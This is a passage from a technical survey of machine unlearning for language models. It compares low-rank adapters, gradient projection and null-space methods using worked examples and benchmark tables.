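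|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain term | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.323 |
| Plain task vectors | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.296 | 0.303 |
| WAGLE | 0.473 | 0.431 | 0.301 | 0.373 |
| ALKN without soft weighting of tokens | 0.502 | 0.417 | 0.335 | 0.234 |
| ALKN without the mask | 0.505 | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.307 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.331 |

ALKN's lead over the other methods is largest after the fifth request, when it had kept 87 per cent of its original utility and NPO had kept 35 per cent. The 87 per cent is lower than the "over 95%" given in the paper's introduction. WAGLE performed poorly on the early requests, since its overlap on the first was still 0.767.

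The mask accounts for up to 0.064 of ALKN's final utility. Part of that gain reflects slightly weaker forgetting, because the version without a mask ended with a lower overlap. Weighting tokens softly made a larger difference, and without it the model clearly forgot too much. The mask may also have made the result less like a retrained model. After the fifth request, TOFU's forget quality was 0.79 without the mask and 0.011 with it, and full ALKN did not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on any of the five requests. Again, there was no comparison with a random mask whose density changed in the same way.

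Three Harry Potter books were a harder sequence to unlearn because they share characters and plot. Unlearning all three reduced Llama-2-7B's word overlap on the knowledge about the books that it was supposed to keep from 0.694 to 0.459 with ALKN (a loss of about a third), 0.372 with WAGLE and zero with NPO. On general text that the model had probably seen in training, overlap fell from 0.764 to 0.562 with ALKN and 0.459 with WAGLE. The model also forgot more with ALKN than with WAGLE, with an average overlap on the books themselves of 0.179 against 0.295.

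## Updating low-rank adapters instead of the full weights

A weight mask is only as good as the score that selects the weights. A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), needs no such score. The engineer freezes a weight matrix W₀, trains two much smaller matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W = W₀ + BA.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the engineer trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the number in the full matrix. This mainly saves memory, because optimisers such as AdamW store a gradient and two running averages for every trainable number. Adapters are therefore a common default. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), which tests removing outdated programming interfaces from code models, uses rank-16 adapters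 for every unlearning method it compares.

A low-rank adapter can change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently. With rank 1, for example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row of numbers. The adapter also leaves the matrix's output unchanged for any input orthogonal to all the rows of A. Ordinary training does nothing to make inputs from retained text meet this condition, but projected adapters are designed to.

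### Why a standard adapter forgets slowly

Engineers normally start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model is unchanged. If G is the unlearning gradient arranged as a matrix, the first plain step changes the weights by

−η·G·AᵀA,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The step keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the r directions given by the rows of A. For random directions and 4,096 columns, a rank of 8 keeps on average 8/4,096, or 0.2 per cent, of the gradient's squared length. A also trains after the first step, and AdamW rescales small gradients, so the handicap shrinks, but the adapter starts out facing mostly the wrong way.

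In the four-weight example, the random starting values of A determine how much the forget loss falls and whether the retain loss rises or falls. Written as matrices, u has rows (4, −3) and (1, 2), and r has rows (−2, −1) and (3, 0.5). If A is (1, 1)/√2, the step is −η times a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). All four weights move, the forget loss falls by 5η instead of 30η, and the retain loss falls by 3.75η. If A is (1, 0), the forget loss falls by 17η but the retain loss rises by 5η.

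In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues tested adapters on passages that GPT-Neo models could recite from their training data. They tried to remove 32 passages of 200 tokens each, with Wikitext as the retain set. They stopped once the model recited the passages no better than text it had never seen, or after 20 epochs. Standard adapters trained with GradDiff sometimes failed to reach this target. Training longer or raising the learning rate made the model forget enough but damaged its other abilities. Adapters on the attention query and value matrices alone, a common choice for ordinary fine-tuning, were not enough in a 125-million-parameter model. Unlearning succeeded much more often when the MLPs had adapters too.

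### The inverted hinge loss

Cha and colleagues made two changes, which together they call LoKU. The first replaces gradient ascent with a bounded loss. At each position in the forget text, let p be the probability of the correct token and q the probability of the most likely other token. The inverted hinge loss is

1 + p − q.

The inverted hinge loss is close to 2 when the model is certain of the correct token and close to 0 when it is certain of the alternative. If p and q are the probabilities of these two tokens, the loss's gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is p·(1 − p + q), compared with 1 − p under gradient ascent. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the gradients are similar, at 0.135 and 0.1. Once p has fallen to 0.01 and q has risen to 0.9, the inverted hinge loss has a gradient of only 0.019, while gradient ascent has one of 0.99, so gradient ascent is strongest on tokens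 the model has already forgotten.

The loss also trains the model to produce the runner-up token instead, which should keep its text fluent. But that token may begin another wording of the same answer, and the loss would then reward a paraphrase of the forgotten fact.

### Choosing the adapter's starting point

The second change, FILA, replaces the random initialization. For every weight, it divides the Fisher information on the forget set by the Fisher information on the retain set. A high ratio means the weight matters more for the forget text than for the retained text. FILA then initializes B and A so that their product best approximates the original matrix W, with errors counting for more in weights with high ratios.

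Solving this problem exactly would be slow, so the method gives all weights in a row the same importance, the square root of the row's summed ratios. It multiplies each row of W by its importance, takes the r largest components of a singular value decomposition (a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-1 pieces), and undoes the row scaling to get the starting pair B\* and A\*. It then replaces the frozen matrix with W − B\*A\*, so that adding B\*A\* still gives W and the model behaves as before. Training can then directly update a part of W that matters for the forget set.

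These are the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with rank 16. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Weights trained | Forget loss | Epochs | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Dialogue score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| All | GradDiff | 8.0 | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| All | Inverted hinge | 6.6 | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
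| Adapter | GradDiff | 14.0 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 61.1 |
| Adapter with FILA | GradDiff | 6.8 | 44.8 | 9.3 | 68.7 |
| Adapter | Inverted hinge | 17.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| Adapter with FILA | Inverted hinge | 10.3 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

FILA speeds up the changes that the loss function produces, whether good or bad. With the inverted hinge loss, it saves about seven epochs and improves dialogue performance and perplexity, but with GradDiff it makes perplexity worse. The best results in the table come from training all the weights with the inverted hinge loss. In this experiment, the adapter saved memory but reduced quality, and LoKU recovered some of that quality.

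### More rank can mean more damage

Cha and colleagues also ran TOFU for five epochs at four ranks. On Forget10 with Llama-2-7B, higher ranks did more harm under GradDiff but not under LoKU. The last two columns show LoKU's forget quality and the word overlap between its answers and the forgotten ones.

| Rank | GradDiff utility | LoKU utility | LoKU forget quality | LoKU overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
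| 4 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 |

The retrained model has a utility of 0.63 and an overlap of 0.40. At ranks above 4, LoKU overshoots, leaving the model less able to answer than a model that never saw the authors. Across two models, three forget-set sizes and four ranks, LoKU passed the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05 in only 2 of 24 cases. LoKU is mainly good at preserving utility, and it matches the retrained model well only if unlearning stops at the right moment.

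An adapter limits the rank of the change but not its size. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of GradDiff on adapters to this. The logits keep growing because the gradient from the ascent term never vanishes. The paper proves that if the inputs to the last layer stay bounded, its weights must grow without limit. In its experiments, the growth was much stronger in the MLPs than in attention.

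Garg and colleagues' remedy is to pass every entry of BA in the MLPs through a bounded function φ, giving W₀ + φ(BA). They use tanh or sin(ω·BA), where ω is a positive constant. With the sine version, φ(BA) can have a high rank even though the number of trainable values stays the same. They say the method doesn't suit full fine-tuning because φ(W) would overwrite what the model has learned. Applying φ only to the change in the weights could avoid that, but without the adapter's memory saving. On TOFU, they report forget quality orders of magnitude above earlier adapter methods, but unlearning can still clearly fail after a gain that large, for example if forget quality rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶.

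### LUNE

*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter by gradient descent on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", instead of using gradient ascent. It uses no retain set. An instruction-tuned model writes the candidate answers, and a filter removes those that hedge or repeat the true fact. The paper describes the loss as lowering the probability of these "undesired" answers, but the formula raises it. The true answer becomes less likely only because the false one becomes more likely, so LUNE is closer to editing a fact than to reproducing a model that never learned it.

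Liu and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on four datasets and found that increasing the rank from 2 to 16 improved both forgetting and general ability, after which the gains levelled off. They recommend a rank of 8 or 16. Their result differs from the GradDiff runs of Cha and colleagues probably because descent on a false answer has a natural stopping point. Their main measure also counts any response without the true answer as a success, so it can't detect overshooting. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), which reconstructs full-model gradients from adapters, found that raising the rank from 2 to 16 helped most on larger datasets such as MUSE. On the smaller RWKU, a set of real-world facts, the extra forgetting reduced general ability more.

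LUNE beat a full fine-tuning baseline on every measure. On RWKU, for example, it suppressed 88.5 per cent of the target answers and kept 93.7 per cent of general performance, against 85.1 and 89.4 for full training. But the same paper contains a cleaner comparison that points the other way. For an earlier method that also trains on false answers, Liu and colleagues switched from full training to an adapter and kept the data and other settings the same. The adapter was slightly worse on all four measures in all four datasets:

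| Dataset | Suppressed, full training (%) | Suppressed, adapter (%) | Ability kept, full training (%) | Ability kept, adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT | 91.6 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| RWKU | 85.0 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| KnowUnDo | 88.9 | 87.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| TOFU | 85.7 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 |

Much of LUNE's lead must come from its other choices, such as early stopping and varied false answers. The quality of those answers mattered far more than the type of update. Suppression on RWKU fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent when the answers were vague, such as "Paris may not always be considered France's capital", and to 65.3 per cent when they were loosely related. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) likewise improved adapters by changing what they train on. Its framework targets both the unwanted fact and the paths of related facts that support it. This raised the effectiveness score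 of gradient ascent on an adapter from 0.109 to 0.789, though with larger losses in nearby knowledge and reasoning.

The claim that LUNE reduces computing requirements by about a factor of ten also calls for caution. By the paper's own analysis, each step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole frozen model. Most of the time saving comes from comparing a short run on a few false answers with fine-tuning on a full dataset.

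### Adapters against full training

*DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, running the same losses on Llama-2-7B with all weights trainable and with rank-8 adapters. One forget loss teaches the model to say "I don't know", and the other makes its predictions as uncertain as possible. Joint updates add the forget and retain gradients at every step, while the alternating scheme takes five retain steps after each forget step. The scores average forgetting and utility on TOFU, out of 100.

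| Forget loss and updates | Forget01: full | Forget01: adapter | Forget05: full | Forget05: adapter | Forget10: full | Forget10: adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", joint | 55.7 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| "I don't know", alternating | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Uncertainty, joint | 77.8 | 85.0 | 77.4 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 84.5 |
| Uncertainty, alternating | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 81.7 |

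With joint updates, the adapter usually performs better because full training destroys so much utility. On Forget01 with the "I don't know" loss, utility was 73.1 with the adapter and 38.6 without it. With alternating updates, full training preserves utility and always outperforms the adapter, by a margin that grows with the size of the forget set. So the adapter seems to protect the model mainly from an overly aggressive training schedule, and a gentler schedule protects it better. Zhong and colleagues think a rank-8 change has too few degrees of freedom for larger forget sets. They tested only that rank, so slow training could also explain the gap.

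On MUSE, whether adapters unlearn better than full training depends on the data. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) searched over ranks from 16 to 128, two learning rates and other adapter settings for Llama-2-7B. With NPO and a retain term, the adapter reduced verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books to 22.7, compared with 54.6 for full training. On news articles, the adapter did worse, with recall of 46.4 compared with 26.9 for full training. Utility was almost the same for both methods on both datasets. The adapter baseline's performance in the WAGLE experiments also varied between TOFU and WMDP.

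### Detaching and merging

An engineer can store the adapter BA separately from the model. If unlearning goes wrong, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage. But a separate adapter erases nothing from the original weights, so anyone with the model files can leave it out and recover everything it suppressed. A separate adapter may be acceptable for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and wants to stop a chatbot from giving certain answers, but it is a poor response to a request to delete personal data and useless for weights released to the public.

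Several adapters on one model can also interfere with each other. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes how Gao and colleagues keep the adapters for successive unlearning requests orthogonal to one another to reduce this interference.

Rollback is harder with FILA because it subtracts B\*A\* from the frozen weights before training. Deleting the trained adapter leaves W − B\*A\*, which is neither the original model nor the unlearned one. To restore the original model, the engineer must have kept B\* and A\* or a copy of W.

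Merging means computing W₀ + BA once and storing only the result. This removes the adapter's small amount of extra computation and the easy way of switching it off. Apart from rounding, though, the merged model computes the same internal vectors and outputs as the model with a separate adapter, so if the adapter only hid a fact, the merged weights still contain it. Someone with a copy of the original weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover BA. Even without a copy, an attacker who fine-tunes a rank-8 adapter has enough capacity to undo a rank-8 unlearning update completely, because −BA has the same rank as BA. The attacker would still have to find the right values, but merging does not make that harder.

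## Removing the part of an update that conflicts with retained knowledge

A low-rank adapter limits the rank of an update, but it does not steer the update away from retained knowledge. The retain gradient r shows which weight changes would raise the retain loss, so several methods use it to correct each unlearning step before applying it.

### How a step changes the retain loss

If training changes the weights by Δ, the retain loss changes by

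r·Δ + ½·Δ·HΔ + smaller terms,

where H is the Hessian of the retain loss, which describes its curvature. A plain unlearning step has Δ = −η·u, so the change is

−η·r·u + ½·η²·u·Hu + smaller terms.

When the learning rate η is small, the change in the retain loss is approximately −η·r·u. If r·u is negative, the retain loss rises, so forgetting and retention conflict. In the four-weight example, u = (4, −3, 1, 2) and r = (−2, −1, 3, 0.5), so r·u is −1 and the retain loss rises by about η.

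One remedy is the sign rule, which updates a weight only if its entries in u and r have the same sign. Every remaining product rᵢuᵢ is positive, so to first order the step can only lower the retain loss.

Projection instead looks for the update p that is closest to u among those with r·p = 0. The solution subtracts the component of u that lies along r:

p = u − (r·u/|r|²)·r,

where |r|² is the sum of the squared entries of r. Here |r|² is 14.25, so p is u + 0.07·r.

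| Update | Direction of the step | Fall in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (4, −3, 1, 2) | 30η | +η |
| Sign rule | (0, −3, 1, 2) | 14η | −7η |
| Projection | (3.86, −3.07, 1.21, 2.04) | 29.9η | 0 |

Projection keeps 99.8 per cent of the forgetting, while the sign rule keeps only 14/30, or 47 per cent. The share lost to projection is the squared cosine of the angle between u and r, which is tiny when the two are nearly perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a space of billions of weights usually are. However, the sign rule also lowers the retain loss, which leaves a margin for error that projection lacks.

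Projection is likely to leave some error, because it removes the first-order term but not the curvature term, which is of order η². Suppose the retain loss in the example has a curvature of 1 in every direction and η is 0.1. The curvature term then adds 0.15 to the retain loss, more than the 0.1 increase that projection prevented. Halving η and taking twice as many steps halves the total error, provided the engineer recomputes r at each step. Curvature matters most in a well-trained model, where the retain loss is near a minimum, so r is close to zero and the first-order term predicts the damage poorly.

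### MUDMAN and the sign rule

Sondej and colleagues made the sign rule the core of MUDMAN, the method they also used to compare gate matrices with other targets. They argue that pretraining has left the weights close to optimal, so it is better to avoid damage than to repair it later by training on the retain set. Each round of MUDMAN works as follows:

1. Every few rounds, copy the main model. The copy, called the adversary, stands in for an attacker who wants the knowledge back.
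2. Compute the main model's retain gradient, add it to a running average, and move the main model a small step against that average.
3. Train the adversary for one step on the forget set.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary and divide it by its length.
5. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the running average, and apply the rest to the main model.

The method keeps a running average of the retain gradient because the signs from a single batch of retained text are noisy. Sondej and colleagues also tried averaging the unlearning gradient, but this used more memory and brought no benefit. Computing the unlearning gradient on the adversary doesn't weaken the sign rule, because the retain gradient still comes from the model being updated.

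Dividing the gradient by its length (normalisation) keeps the steps from shrinking as gradients get smaller late in a run, which slowed unlearning when normalisation wasn't used. In a test on Pythia-14M, the forget loss after relearning was 8.5 with normalisation and 4.8 without it. Several ways of normalising worked about equally well.

Sondej and colleagues tried to remove the ability to write Python and knowledge of molecular biology from small models. The retain set was Wikitext for Python and other pretraining text for molecular biology. An automated search tuned each method and scored it after relearning, as in their comparison of matrices. The search still had to reject runs that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05, so the sign rule doesn't keep that loss constant by itself. In the WMDP experiment, the limit was a one-point drop in MMLU accuracy.

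MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method that also trains against simulated attackers, in every setting. Sondej and colleagues report a 40 per cent improvement in the abstract, but they compared MUDMAN with an adapted version of TAR. To match their own set-up, they merged TAR's two training loops into one and left out its initial stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations. The original TAR might have done better. They also tuned each method against the same relearning procedure they used to score it, so the results show how well a method can prepare for one known attack.

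In the ablations, removing the sign rule worsened results by far the most, and the rule accounted for most of the lead over TAR. The adversary and normalisation both clearly helped on WMDP, but in some other settings removing one of them made no significant difference. The adversary didn't help when the target was a tendency towards cruelty instead of knowledge or a skill.

Sondej and colleagues also tested three variants that they did not adopt. One added up the absolute sizes of the retain gradients, much as GRAIL does, to protect every weight to which the retain set is sensitive, but it worked less well than the sign rule. Another ranked the weights by a score and updated only the highest-ranked ones. The best share to update was around half, which is also roughly the share of weights where the two signs agree, so they kept the simpler sign rule. The third computed the unlearning gradient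 just once, on the original model. It matched the adversary early in the run and then fell behind, presumably because the model had moved too far from the point where the gradient was accurate.

### GRU projects only when there is a conflict

Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, have long used projection to protect earlier tasks. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to unlearning. At each step, GRU checks whether the dot product of the unlearning gradient and a running average of retain gradients is negative. If it is, GRU uses projection to remove the conflicting part of the update. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged, since the step should already lower the retain loss. GRU then shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit, to reduce the damage from noisy estimates.

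The conflict grows during unlearning. On TOFU's Forget05 task, Wang and colleagues tracked the cosine between the unlearning and retain gradients. Under gradient ascent and NPO, the cosine fell sharply while the retain loss rose, but with GRU both stayed steady. This is a reason to recompute the correction at every step. WAGLE and SalUn don't recompute their masks that often.

Wang and colleagues added GRU to five forget losses and report that it improved both forget quality and utility on TOFU in every case. With gradient ascent on Forget05, the logarithm of Llama-2-7B's forget quality rose from −16.93 to −3.52. This is a large improvement on a very poor result, but it still misses the usual threshold of 0.05, whether the logarithm is base 10 (−1.3) or base e (−3.0). The gain also reflects the length limit and a search over up to 84 combinations of GRU's two settings. With GRU added, no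 single forget loss was best in every task.

A theorem in the paper states that GRU still reaches a local optimum of the forget loss unless the two gradients come to point in exactly opposite directions. The proof assumes that the forget loss is bounded below, which rules out gradient ascent. It also assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW.

GRU needs a retain set, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased one can undermine it. They also propose a version, TRU, that uses only the forget set. For each forget example, TRU computes a task vector (the weight change from fine-tuning on that example) and corrects it to protect the other forget examples, which serve as a substitute retain set. It then subtracts the average of the corrected vectors from the model. Without retain data, Llama-2-7B kept a utility of 0.47 on Forget10 with TRU and 0.29 with NPO; the retrained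 model scored 0.61. The substitute retain set is an odd compromise, since the model should forget those examples too, and forget quality remained far below the threshold.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) also separates conflicting forget and retain gradients, as part of a method that trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights and internal activations.

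### One retain gradient or several

GRU protects only the average retain loss. Suppose r in the four-weight example is the average of the gradients of two retain examples, (−6, 1, 3, 1) and (2, −3, 3, 0). The projected step leaves the average loss unchanged to first order, but it raises the loss on one example by 20.6η and lowers it on the other by the same amount. A constraint on the average retain loss has the same weakness.

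OrthoGrad, a 2025 method by Shamsian and colleagues, computes a separate gradient for each retain example in the batch. It then subtracts the part of the unlearning gradient that can be written as a linear combination of those gradients. To first order, the resulting update leaves the loss on each of those examples unchanged, not just their average loss. This guarantee does not extend to examples outside the batch.

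Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, left OrthoGrad out of their comparison because separate gradients take a lot of memory and time in a large model. They add that its developers did not test it on the benchmarks for language-model unlearning. OrthoGrad's benefit for language models is therefore an open question.

### Why Adam breaks the guarantee

All of these calculations assume that the weights move by exactly −η times the corrected gradient. Adam, and its variant AdamW, don't do this. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by

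−η·m/√v.

On the first step, after a standard correction for starting the averages at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by η, in a direction set by the gradient's sign.

The projected gradient in the four-weight example, (3.86, −3.07, 1.21, 2.04), has the signs (1, −1, 1, 1). Their product with r is

−2 + 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 2.5,

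not 0. The original u has the same signs, so Adam would take exactly the same first step without the projection. The retain loss happens to fall by 2.5η here, but that is luck. If the projected gradient were (4, 1) and the retain gradient (1, −4), their product would be 0, but Adam's first step would raise the retain loss by 3η.

Later steps depend on more than the signs, but Adam still rescales the update to each weight differently. Its average m also includes projected gradients from earlier steps, which were perpendicular to the retain gradients at those steps but not necessarily to the current one.

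The sign rule works better with Adam because rescaling an entry by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so each remaining entry still lowers the retain loss. In the example, Adam's first step after the sign rule would lower that loss by 4.5η. However, the average m can keep moving a weight for a while after the rule has frozen it. Applying the mask to Adam's final step instead of to the gradient prevents this. MUDMAN avoids the problem by taking plain steps without this average.

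### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

Zhou and colleagues designed Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning (GU) to take the optimiser into account. It can be added to any gradient-based forget loss. At intervals, GU computes the gradient of a KL retain penalty and adds it to a small set of protected directions if it differs enough from those already there. Before each optimiser step, GU rescales the forget gradient and the protected directions using Adam's second-moment estimate, v, removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along those directions, and reverses the scaling. To save memory, it does this only in the last few layers, the final normalisation and the output matrix.

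The general idea is right, but the published algorithm has two apparent errors. The first concerns the scaling. To leave the retain loss unchanged under Adam, the corrected gradient p has to satisfy

Σ pᵢ·rᵢ/√vᵢ = 0.

The algorithm divides both gradients by √v before making them perpendicular, so it actually ensures that

Σ pᵢ·rᵢ/vᵢ = 0.

This counts Adam's scaling twice, so some conflict can remain. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues give a formula with the correct scaling.

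The more serious error is in GU's rule for restoring parts of the gradient that supposedly help retention. Along each protected direction, GU keeps the forget component if its sign is opposite to that of the retain component, on the grounds that this lowers the retain loss. Opposite signs raise the retain loss, according to the formula −η·r·u. The rule would restore the original u exactly in the four-weight example without Adam's scaling. If the experiments used the rule as printed, GU left most of the conflict in place and removed components that would have helped retention.

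The results on TOFU are nevertheless mostly good. The table shows results on Forget05 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Extraction strength should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

| Forget loss | GU | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | No | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.503 |
| GradDiff | Yes | 0.033 | 0.312 | 0.582 |
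| NPO | No | 0.060 | 0.145 | 0.483 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.063 | 0.133 | 0.433 |
| SimNPO | No | 0.247 | 0.607 | 0.634 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.109 | 0.798 | 0.667 |

SimNPO improved on all three measures. GradDiff's forgetting was unchanged and its other two measures improved, while NPO got slightly worse. Across 72 combinations of model, forget-set size and forget loss, GU improved extraction strength on the retain set in 66 and utility in 62. Forgetting improved in 38 and worsened in 21. GU therefore mainly protects retained knowledge, as the theory predicts. It added no more than 3 per cent to the running time and less than 5 per cent to peak memory.

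The effect was much smaller on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. With SimNPO, GU changed hazardous accuracy and MMLU accuracy by no more than 0.2 points each. With a reweighted form of gradient ascent, GU raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5 per cent, about the level of guessing, to 55.0. Accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 24.6 to 38.2 per cent, compared with 44.5 before unlearning, because much of the forgetting had come from the collapse that GU prevented.

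GU's ablations suggest that the exact geometry matters less than the theory implies. With SimNPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.39 without GU, 0.21 with a projection that ignored Adam's scaling, and 0.17 with one that included it. When plain stochastic gradient descent replaced AdamW, GU lowered extraction strength from 0.42 to 0.20, the same reduction as with AdamW and the scaling. On a 1-billion-parameter model, protecting one direction per matrix gave the same forgetting as protecting 32, and nearly the same utility. This weakens the case for protecting many directions on TOFU, but TOFU's retain set consists of very similar question-answer pairs, and a more varied set might need more.

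### LOCUS projects and then masks

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) combines projection with a weight mask in a three-stage method called LOCUS. LOCUS first pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. It swaps internal activations between the two, in both directions, and measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes. It keeps the top fifth of the layers, then the top fifth of the attention and MLP blocks within those layers, then the top fifth of the matrices within those blocks. A mask then selects the 1 per cent of weights in these matrices with the largest product of weight and gradient.

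Next, LOCUS edits these matrices directly so that they respond less to the input directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, while sparing directions prominent in retained text. Finally, it trains for 100 steps. At each step, it projects the unlearning gradient away from the gradients of 16 batches of retained text, applies the mask, and passes the result to AdamW.

These results are for Qwen3-8B, in per cent. WMDP accuracy is the average over biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and utility is relative to the original model.

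| Method | WMDP accuracy | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1 | 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 39.8 | 87.4 |
| GradDiff, all weights | 41.3 | 91.2 |
| Change to internal representations | 42.9 | 94.0 |
| LOCUS | 38.9 | 95.8 |

LOCUS kept the most utility and forgot slightly more than the others. Its advantage in utility may be larger than the table shows. Averaging the paper's results on the five benchmarks, using its definition of utility, gives 95.8 per cent for LOCUS but only about 79 per cent for gradient ascent. However, 38.9 per cent is still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and Das and Roy did not include NPO or SimNPO in the comparison.

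The forgetting was also slower to reverse with LOCUS than with gradient ascent, but it did not last. Das and Roy fine-tuned the unlearned models with a rank-8 adapter on 100 biosecurity examples. After 25 steps, biosecurity accuracy was 44.5 per cent with LOCUS and 61.0 per cent with gradient ascent. After 100 steps, it was 58.4 and 64.5 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for the original model.

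Applying a mask after a projection can undo the projection. Suppose a mask in the four-weight example allows only the first two weights to change. Masking the projected gradient leaves (3.86, −3.07, 0, 0), which gives a step that raises the retain loss by 4.65η, only slightly less than the 5η from masking u without projection. Masking both gradients before projecting instead gives the update (2, −4, 0, 0), which leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order and lowers the forget loss by 20η.

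Das and Roy recognise that masking disturbs the projection. To measure the effect, they divided the length of the masked gradient's component in the protected directions by the gradient's total length. A value of 0 means that the projection is intact, and 1 means that the masked gradient lies entirely in the protected directions. For the three models they tested, the ratio averaged between 0.028 and 0.035 and never exceeded 0.058. Masking therefore did much less harm than in the four-weight example. But they give no figure for the gradient without projection, which might have been nearly perpendicular to the protected directions anyway. They also took the measurement before AdamW rescaled the gradient, so it doesn't describe the actual change in the weights.

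The projection's measured benefit was small. At a WMDP accuracy of around 43 per cent, Qwen3-8B kept 95.7 per cent of its utility with the projection and 94.8 per cent without it, a difference about as large as the typical variation between runs. The gap widened when the model had to forget more. In the ablations, leaving out the search for relevant components worsened results the most on all three models. Choosing components by their causal effect also lowered WMDP accuracy more than choosing the same number at random, especially when LOCUS could change only a few.

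## Keeping updates out of the directions that retained text uses

Projection against the retain gradient protects the retain loss, and only for small steps. Null-space projection instead protects the outputs of individual layers, whatever the size of the step. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into the output Wx. If unlearning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

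When ΔWx is zero, the update doesn't change the matrix's output for x. Suppose this holds for every input that the retained text produces, in every matrix that unlearning changes. The first changed matrix then gives the same outputs on that text as before, so the next one receives the same inputs and also gives the same outputs. This continues up to the model's predictions, so any loss computed on that text stays the same.

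### Finding the free directions

An update can safely act on any direction along which no retained input has a component. To find these directions, the engineer runs the retained text through the model, collects each input x to a layer, and adds up the products xxᵀ. The sum is the Gram matrix, which is d × d for a layer with d inputs, however many tokens the retained text contains. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared components of the retained inputs along it. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no retained input has a component along that direction.

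Suppose a layer takes two numbers, and the retained text produces only the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2). The Gram matrix has rows (20, 10) and (10, 5). Its eigenvectors are (2, 1), with eigenvalue 25, and (1, −2), with eigenvalue 0, so an update may act only on the direction (1, −2). The projection matrix N for that direction has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8), and the engineer multiplies the update by N on the right.

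This example reuses the earlier unlearning gradient, with rows (4, −3) and (1, 2), but not the earlier retain gradient. After projection, the rows are (2, −4) and (−0.6, 1.2). Both give zero when multiplied by (2, 1), so the update does not change the layer's outputs on the retained inputs. The forget loss still falls by 21.8η, compared with 30η for the plain step.

### Why engineers need a threshold

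In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, because a retain set usually has far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, and a few unusual tokens are enough to give every direction some use. If the retained text in the example also produced the small input (0.1, −0.2), the second eigenvalue would be 0.05, and a rule that allowed updates only in directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero would forbid any update.

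Engineers therefore allow updates along directions with small eigenvalues. With an eigenvalue threshold of γ, the total change in the layer's outputs on the retained inputs is at most √γ times the size of the update, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 would allow the same step as before, and the output for (0.1, −0.2) would change by −η·(1, −0.3).

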